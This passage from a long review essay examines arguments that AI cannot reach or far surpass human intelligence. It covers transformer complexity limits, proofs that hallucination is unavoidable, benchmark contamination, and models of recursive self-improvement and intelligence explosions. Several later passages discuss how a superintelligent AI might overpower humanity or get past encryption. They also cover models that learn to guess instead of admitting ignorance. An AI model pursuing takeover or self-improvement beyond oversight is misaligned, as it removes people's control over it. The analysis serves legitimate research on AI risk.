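Landgrebe and Smith reply that each version of a language model is one very long, fixed equation, and that an engineered machine always has a fixed set of possible states. That describes a model between updates, but even then its input can include the current conversation and documents written after its training. Simon adds that a network's parameters keep changing while it trains. The 2026 paper considers whether learning systems could stay reliable as their circumstances keep changing. It confidently concludes that they couldn't, but doesn't prove it.

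### Two replies from theory

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved universal approximation theorems for neural networks. These imply that a large enough network with a single layer between input and output can come as close as you like to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, then some network could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

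- The theorems show that a suitable network exists but not that training would find it.
- They cover fixed functions on bounded inputs, whereas the range of situations in nature is open and shifting.
- They assume that there is a stable function to approximate, which is what non-ergodicity calls into question.

They are right about training. The other two answers are weaker, because a person's responses can change while the function stays the same. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but we can treat everything the person has experienced up to that moment as the input. The probabilities of the different answers can then be a fixed function of that input, and a human lifetime is finite. The function would be enormous and so harder to find, but its size doesn't rule out its existence.

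The second reply relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate it.

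Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain atom by atom. But they concede a lot by arguing only that we can't obtain the right model, although one may exist. They are materialists, and unlike Penrose they don't claim that the brain does anything uncomputable.

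They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. But a person doesn't predict an open environment either. A simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones would react to events much as the person would, which would meet their own definition of general AI.

### Whether general AI needs a model of the brain

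*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the book's premise that the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks this confuses reproducing how the brain works with producing the same abilities by any means. AI researchers mostly want the abilities. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people can fly without understanding feathers.

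Simon makes a related distinction using hurricanes. Nobody can predict exactly when and where a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but scientists can build models that simulate typical hurricanes. Similarly, an AI with human-level intelligence wouldn't have to match any particular person.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for a perfect copy. They say nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. They also say engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.

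Modern AI doesn't fit that last claim well. Developers have built language models even though they can't predict how the models will answer most new questions. The same reply quotes Landgrebe's earlier remark that designing deep neural networks is "like alchemy", because designers try different data and architectures until something works. Landgrebe meant this as a limitation, and it is one if you need a guarantee that the system is reliable. But it also means people can make something useful without first having a theory of how it works.

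Rapaport's other main objection is to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine and say that the obstacle is mathematical, as it is for the halting problem. Turing proved that the halting problem can't be solved, but they have no such proof for complex systems. They argue that no known mathematics is adequate, that a breakthrough would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled one out. Rapaport answers that people before Newton could have said much the same about physics. Present methods may well be inadequate, but it doesn't follow that all future ones will be.

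### Why people cope

People, like machines, live in a changing world and get their knowledge from the past. If a system formed by past experience can't handle new situations, people shouldn't be able to either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability. But an adult has had decades of preparation, on top of what evolution built in.

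Simon questions how well people cope. Individuals don't do well in hurricanes or stock market crashes, and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. People don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the whole system, and if it means getting by with rough approximations, computers can use them too.

Landgrebe and Smith accept a similar version of the dilemma but say it refutes an argument they don't make. They think people cope because they evolved among complex systems and are complex systems themselves, which no machine can be. Simon had pointed out that simple rules on a computer can produce patterns that evolve and interact in complicated ways. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such output only resembles that of a complex system. But their definition of general AI refers to how well a machine copes, not what it really is,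 so they would have to show that only a complex system can cope as well as people do, and they haven't.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Many people think AI systems' rising scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, refute arguments like this one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the scores are unreliable, partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which leading models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026.

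OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults in the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they demanded details that the problem description never mentioned. The other fault was contamination, as every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

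Contamination raises scores, while bad tests lower them. The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set.

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder replacement. They say that it used private commercial code and that leading models at first scored about 23% on it, though they acknowledge that some of the drop reflects harder tasks. But 23% was the early score on the public part of the test. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-Bench Pro* that the best model solved 17.8% of the problems on the private code.

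Scores on the public part then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. That result is doubtful too, because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. So neither the low early scores nor the high later ones are strong evidence.

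Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test doesn't show that machines lack the ability, and that the audits don't prove their thesis. But they predict that fresh, well-guarded tests will show that machines can't cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Even a sound coding test would be very different from their examples of coping, which include looking after small children in a playground and answering a heckler with a witty reply.

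## The argument that language models have provable limits

Landgrebe and Smith have no theorem showing that training can't produce general AI. But researchers have proved limits on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and some critics use these limits to argue that language models will never be reliable at complex work. Most of these theorems belong in the "insufficient capacity" row of Guerzhoy's taxonomy, because they hold however well someone trains the model.

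### What one pass can do

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position uses an operation called attention to collect information from earlier positions, then combines it with its own. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next.

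A layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, so engineers can spread the work over many chips. But one pass has only as many consecutive stages as the model has layers, so a longer text adds work without lengthening the longest chain of steps that depend on one another.

The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person reading from left to right only has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer with "hard" attention, in which each attention unit looks at a single position, can't compute parity for long strings. Setting a small share of the bits in the right way confines all the attention units to a few positions. The output then depends on only a handful of the remaining bits, and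 flipping any of the others changes the correct answer but not the output.

Real models use "soft" attention, a weighted average over all positions, and the limit is weaker for them. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built by hand a two-layer transformer that correctly computes the parity of a string of any length, but the transformers they trained on the task didn't learn it.

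The construction also needs very precise numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that if every number in the model has a fixed number of bits, one pass can't compute parity for long strings. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that if the number of bits may grow like the logarithm of the input length, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, using polynomially many gates that each check whether at least k of their inputs are 1.

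Parity is in TC⁰. For the string 1011, four gates check whether it contains at least one, two, three and four 1s, and output 1, 1, 1 and 0. The next stage adds the first and third outputs and subtracts the second and fourth, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

Other simple tasks are probably outside TC⁰. One is working out the final order of five cups from a list of n shuffles. Another is evaluating a long arithmetic expression with many nested brackets. Both are beyond a single pass if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve when the number of stages grows like log n. Most theorists believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

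Merrill and Sabharwal limit their theorem to exact answers on long enough inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, as language models normally do.

### What written steps add

A model that writes out its intermediate results, a practice called chain of thought, can use each result in its next pass. For example, to evaluate 2 × (3 + 4 × 6), keeping only remainders after division by 7, the model can write 2 × (3 + 3), then 2 × 6, then 5. Each line requires only one small calculation, and the number of consecutive stages of computation grows with the number of lines.

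Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a five-layer transformer of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the intermediate steps. Without those steps, and assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do so only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length.

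Li and colleagues proved more generally that any circuit with T gates can be turned into a transformer that writes T steps. At each step it looks up one gate's two inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it down for later use. This also explains why models in an earlier experiment did no better when they printed a row of dots before answering than when they answered at once. The dots gave them extra passes but held no intermediate results.

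How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Most of the results in the following table come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and the last row comes from the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
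| About log n | Slightly more at best; no known example of a problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything a reader with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything computable |

The fourth row means that a transformer with enough steps can solve every tractable problem, as an ordinary computer can. But the number of steps may be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a big model that many times is probably impractical. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that transformers with one kind of hard attention need a number of steps at least proportional to the input's length, even for parity and multiplication.

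These theorems are about what some transformer could do, but training might not find that transformer. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks, including arithmetic. With worked steps in the training data, three-layer models were almost perfect. Without those steps, accuracy was mostly below 60%, even for deeper models. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. In similar experiments by Li and colleagues, models without written steps did no better than chance on a version of the cups problem.

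Large models also depend on their written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that erasing the chain of thought of open models lowered their accuracy on two sets of maths problems by between 52 and 82 percentage points. But the steps help mainly with maths and symbolic reasoning, and do little for questions of knowledge or common sense, according to an analysis of more than 100 papers cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026).

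### Hallucination Stations

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn limits of this kind into a claim about AI products. It compares the computation in one pass with what a task requires. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, one pass takes about N² × d operations, however hard the question is. For example, a small Llama model does about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt.

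Sikka and Sikka present a theorem that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt has length N and contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers can solve some problems in n³ steps that they can't solve in n² steps. They also claim that one model can't check another's work on such tasks. They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task.

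It is true that a language model can't carry out a long calculation in one short pass. But a model usually writes many tokens, and its total computation grows with each one. An agent may run for thousands of passes, so a limit on one pass doesn't limit the agent. The time hierarchy theorem applies to the whole computation, and the only bound it gives depends on how long the model is allowed to run. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the accurate version of this claim, showing that a small increase in the number of steps always makes some new problems solvable.

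The paper's examples are also weaker than they look:

- **Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n², and N² × d is at least 4n⁴ × d. By the paper's own measure, a single pass has more than enough operations.
- **Listing strings.** The paper says a model can't list every string of k tokens, which is true for large k because the list is exponentially long. No computer could print it either. The paper says the same of working out *how many* strings there are, but that takes one formula. With two tokens and a length of 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.
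- **Checking a route.** To confirm that a 20-city tour is the shortest, the paper counts about 10¹⁷ possible routes. A standard method from the 1960s avoids trying them all and takes roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Exact answers do become impractical for much larger tours, but this is true of every known program.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape the limit. Their first reason is that each pass still does the same limited computation, and a single step might need more. But for problems in P, the proofs above break the work into steps that one pass can do. Their second reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. That is a real practical limit, but it depends on the token budget, and the theorem doesn't determine how large that budget can be.

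Proponents of this argument also accept that several models working together can do more than one model can. But one model that reads its own earlier output is doing much the same thing. A model can also write a short program and have a computer run it, in which case the computer does most of the computation.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment from Apple as evidence that reasoning models fail on complex problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles that the researchers could make harder in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping rows of checkers, stacking blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river in a small boat.

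The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. They had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on hard ones. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help.

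Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was about length. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | about 300 |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
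| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

With 15 disks, the answer can't fit into 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models nearly always got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that the experiment had marked models wrong for not solving the river puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which has no solution.

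Shojaee and colleagues then removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they showed that length doesn't explain most of the failures. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within their length limit, and with eight disks they typically made their first mistake after about 40 moves. In the river puzzle they mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

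So these models had trouble carrying out long procedures without a mistake. Even a solver that gets 99% of moves right, with independent errors, would get through all 255 moves correctly only about 8% of the time. But the experiment doesn't show a limit of the transformer. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so the theorems on written steps imply that a suitable transformer could carry out the whole procedure. These models hadn't learned to do it reliably. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that the models did badly on the river puzzle because larger versions of it are rare on the web.

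They defend not allowing programs by comparing the test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The restriction makes sense for measuring what a model can do unaided, but someone who wants to know what an AI system can do has no reason to impose it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tries to turn the theoretical bounds into a practical threshold, a depth of reasoning beyond which a model needs to call tools such as programs.

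### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

In most research, a hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define it as any difference between a model's answer and the correct answer given by some computable function. The earlier example of a sequence that always contradicts its predictor shows that no program can learn every computable function. From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that any language model used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate.

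The theorem doesn't depend on the transformer architecture or the training method. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models need outside help, such as a search engine. But a model combined with a search engine is also a program, so the theorem still applies.

The theorem guarantees that errors exist, but it doesn't imply any particular error rate, and the errors could be on questions that nobody asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply to such proofs.

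The other is that the model has to answer every question. If it may say "I don't know", it can avoid all errors, even on the halting problem. It could run each program for an hour, answer "it stops" if the program has stopped, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. A model that always says "I don't know" is never wrong either, but it is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies the trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. For some problems, any program that answers every case that has a clear answer will sometimes be wrong.

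*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines a different trade-off. An algorithm is given example strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. Allowing a higher rate of wrong strings lets algorithms handle more collections of languages. But for some collections, no algorithm succeeds at any rate if an adversary chooses the language and the examples.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a statistical argument that applies more closely to real models. A model is calibrated if the things it gives a 20% probability turn up about 20% of the time. Suppose the training data has 10,000 mentions of people's birthdays, in which 2,000 people appear exactly once. A standard result implies that about 20% of new mentions (2,000 in 10,000) will be of people who weren't in the data. A calibrated model imitates this mixture,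 so about a fifth of the birthdays it writes belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has to guess those dates, and nearly all the guesses are wrong.

This bound holds for any model design, even if the training data are perfectly accurate. But it covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in the data. The bound also concerns base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers normally train a model further before release, which can reduce hallucination but make the model less well calibrated.

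Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues argue that released models still guess when they don't know an answer because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and none if it admits ignorance, so training for high scores teaches it to guess. They propose changing the scoring of the main tests. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

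## The argument that hardness caps how far AI can surpass people

Some people accept that machines could match human intelligence but expect hard problems to stop them from getting far ahead. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made this case in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a 2014 guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Naam believes people can build digital minds but doubts a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion that would put machines far beyond us almost at once.

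### Naam's arithmetic

Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, simulating atoms exactly is impractical beyond a few electrons, and the steps needed by even the fastest approximate methods grow like N². If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. "That's not escape velocity," he adds, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

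The 70% appears to come from a square root. Twice the brainpower solves an N² problem about 1.41 times as large, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2. But by that rule a team of level 1 could build only an AI of level 1, and Naam had assumed that it built one of level 2. Gwern's simpler objection is that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent.

Naam changed the numbers when he reposted the essay on his own site. In that version, the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next is 19% more intelligent than that, and the series tops out at double the first AI's intelligence. These figures are consistent with each other. If a team of level 1 can build an AI of level 2, then a designer of level C can build one of level 2√C. The levels are then 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching but never reaching 4.

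This rules out a takeoff, but the AIs at the end of the series are still almost four times as intelligent as the team that built the first one. Naam expected the first smarter-than-human AI to start from a weaker position, because he thought it would be no match for the tens of thousands of people whose work had gone into its chips and software.

He also gave the example of Intel, which has tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors. Those processors then help to design the next ones. This loop has helped to keep Moore's law going, but the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same kind of loop and suggests that AI might be different. Better chips speed up the tools that engineers use, whereas AI systems could take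 over a growing share of the research itself.

William Hertling, another writer, replied to Naam in February 2014 with *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to the Drake equation for intelligent life in space, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Naam's exponent of 2 was a similar guess, though researchers have since tried to measure it.

### From hard problems to small consequences

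Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, also used hard problems to argue that people will stay ahead in some areas. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or even impossible for computers. He concluded that, at least for now, people who can "push forward the boundary of computationally hard problems" will never run out of work.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because computationally hard problems are presumably just as hard for people. Myhrvold's own examples of impressive AI were programs that play chess and Go, and Gwern notes that those games are hard in the same way. In October 2026, AI models themselves changed the known limits by finding faster methods for 3-SAT and 3SUM.

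Gwern reconstructs the general argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
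6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together will make little difference.
8. So AI as a whole will make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds each of the first five steps questionable or false. Steps 1 and 2 leave out the approximate and typical-case methods that people use on computationally hard problems every day.

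Whether step 3 is true depends on the problem. Suppose the second column below shows the largest sizes a computer can handle, and we then give it a million times as much computing power.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 70 |

If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, step 3 is right, because even a million times the computing power lets a computer solve only slightly larger problems. But if it takes N² steps, as in Naam's own example, the same increase lets the computer solve problems a thousand times as large.

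Complexity classes also deliberately ignore constant factors. Careful programming and specialised chips can make the same method run orders of magnitude faster, so two agents that face the same theoretical limit can differ greatly in how much they get done. An AI can also use more computers, while a person has only one brain.

Step 4 fails wherever a slight lead decides who wins. Gwern's examples include races won by a fraction of a second and shipping, where profits are only a few per cent of revenue. A shipping company that cut the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals.

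Small advantages also add up, which is a problem for step 5. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If every game is a win or a loss, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, so Carlsen's chances fall from about one in 16 for a single game to one in 500 for the match.

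These examples are all contests in which someone wins by being slightly better. They refute the general claim that small advantages have small effects, but a small advantage may still matter little in work that depends mostly on luck or on slow physical experiments.

Gwern also quotes a remark by Aaronson that applies to the whole argument. If P ≠ NP, that limits every digital computer and plausibly human brains too, so it implies nothing about the difference between the two. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the ones we got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

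Step 7 doesn't account for the fact that software is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test, AI models wrote about 500,000 tokens when working on research tasks for up to eight hours. If that were a researcher's daily output, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

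Having more researchers can't always make up for a lack of ability, though. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard economic model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI.

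### What may stay out of reach of any AI

lazygraduatestudent, a Reddit user who studies complexity theory, answered Gwern in a thread that Gwern later archived. The reply accepts the objections about constant factors and typical cases but says that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. One example is predicting chaotic systems. In the chaotic process described earlier, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x), a small error roughly doubles at each step. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely therefore extends a good forecast by only about ten steps.

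Another example is working out who would win a game of Go, and by how much, from a random starting position. lazygraduatestudent wouldn't be surprised if a quantum computer made from the entire galaxy couldn't do this before the heat death of the universe. But an AI could still beat human players at Go every time, because people can't do it either.

Gwern replied that random Go positions don't come up naturally, and that an agent can sometimes control a process it can't predict. lazygraduatestudent's more natural example was predicting exactly how the world will respond to a political manoeuvre. That seems hard for anyone, though a politician usually only needs to guess better than their opponents.

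lazygraduatestudent also argued that, under plausible assumptions, two people with very simple devices could keep their messages secret from a superintelligence that had no physical access to the devices. Gwern answered that spies rarely need to break a code, because they can attack the devices instead. Both points seem right, since a secure code prevents only one kind of attack.

*10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. That is too strong, since neither could solve a problem that really takes 2ⁿ steps when n is large. lazygraduatestudent argues more moderately that a superintelligent AI would not be all-powerful, but could still be far more capable than people, and dangerous to them.

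lazygraduatestudent also doubts that a fast takeoff is guaranteed. If people take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with much more computing power.

### Naam's example with growing hardware

Besides the N² rule, Naam's arithmetic assumes that the computing power available for research never grows and that each AI starts its design work from scratch. The next table keeps the N² rule and changes the other two assumptions one at a time.

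| Generation | Naam's assumptions | Earlier research still counts | Hardware doubles each generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 32 |
| In the long run | Stays below 4 | Gains about 2 per generation | Doubles every generation |

In the third column, the team's effort of 1 plus the first AI's effort of 2 is 3, and 2√3 is about 3.5. In the last column, the first AI has twice the team's hardware, so its effort is 2 × 2 = 4, and 2√4 = 4.

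The ceiling disappears in both columns, so it doesn't come from the N² rule alone. Naam acknowledged that the graphs in his second post left out ordinary hardware improvements, which are large at the moment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity for AI is doubling worldwide every nine months, and according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Spending can't grow at that rate for long, and in the last column the AI only keeps pace with its hardware. A takeoff on fixed hardware requires an exponent below 1, so that doubling the AI's capability takes less than twice the effort.

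The exponent also depends on what N measures, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with chess ratings. A lead of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If every extra 400 points also takes ten times as much work, difficulty grows exponentially with rating, which is Naam's worst case, but only linearly with the odds of winning, which is exactly the borderline for a takeoff.

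### Measuring the exponent

Economists get round this problem by measuring something with clear units, usually how much computing an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Efficiency doubles when the computing needed halves. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Naam's N² corresponds to r = 0.5, because four times the effort gives twice the result. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

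Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made some of the main estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Tadepalli compares them with others, including a new one for the efficiency of running trained models:

| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running trained AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
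| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but Naam's 0.5 is still inside Tadepalli's range. This difference greatly affects the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's average figures and start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. With Naam's exponent and accumulating research, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and nine doublings take about 190 years.

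Tadepalli argues that r for efficiency isn't enough. AI also has to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly, or those tasks will delay everything else. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support one. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

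The estimates may be too high because computing power also grew quickly in the years they cover. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for about two thirds of research output, the returns fall about threefold, to below 1. Dividing their central values by three gives about 0.4 to 0.6, close to Naam's guess.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can replace computing, using data from four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Labour can replace computing quite easily in one of their models, but hardly at all in another, which allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems.

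If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute, there is a limit on how much they can speed up software progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives one formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. At that speed, a decade of progress would still take only four months.

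For now, the feedback loop seems too weak to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for it to do so, each extra point on an index combining many benchmarks would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it has been rising recently.

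Even if r is well above 1, AI is unlikely to far surpass people instantly. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks quickly towards zero. A large training run can currently take three months or more. If rounds never get shorter than some fixed length, growth stays finite but can still be much faster than exponential.

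## Whether worst-case hardness applies to the problems people meet

Several of the arguments above use the hardest cases of a problem to draw conclusions about the cases a machine would actually face. Fodor's argument works only if the frame problem is hard in everyday life, but the theorem covers only the general problem. The argument Gwern reconstructs starts from the premise that most of an agent's tasks are NP-hard. But an NP-hardness proof guarantees only that some inputs are hard, and those inputs may never come up in practice.

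### Difficulty on typical inputs

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in 1986. In this theory, a problem's average difficulty is defined only for a given probability distribution over its inputs.

Average running time, the obvious measure of typical difficulty, can go from linear to exponential when the same method runs on a slower kind of machine. Suppose a method takes n steps on almost every input of length n and 2ⁿ steps on one input in 2ⁿ. Its average is about n + 1 steps. On a second machine that needs T² steps to do what the first does in T, the rare bad inputs take 2²ⁿ steps, and the average rises above 2ⁿ.

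Levin's definition allows an input to take a long time if it is rare enough. Roughly, a method is fast on average if, for some fixed d, the chance of drawing an input that takes T steps or more is at most nᵈ/T^(1/d). Moving to the slower machine changes only the value of d.

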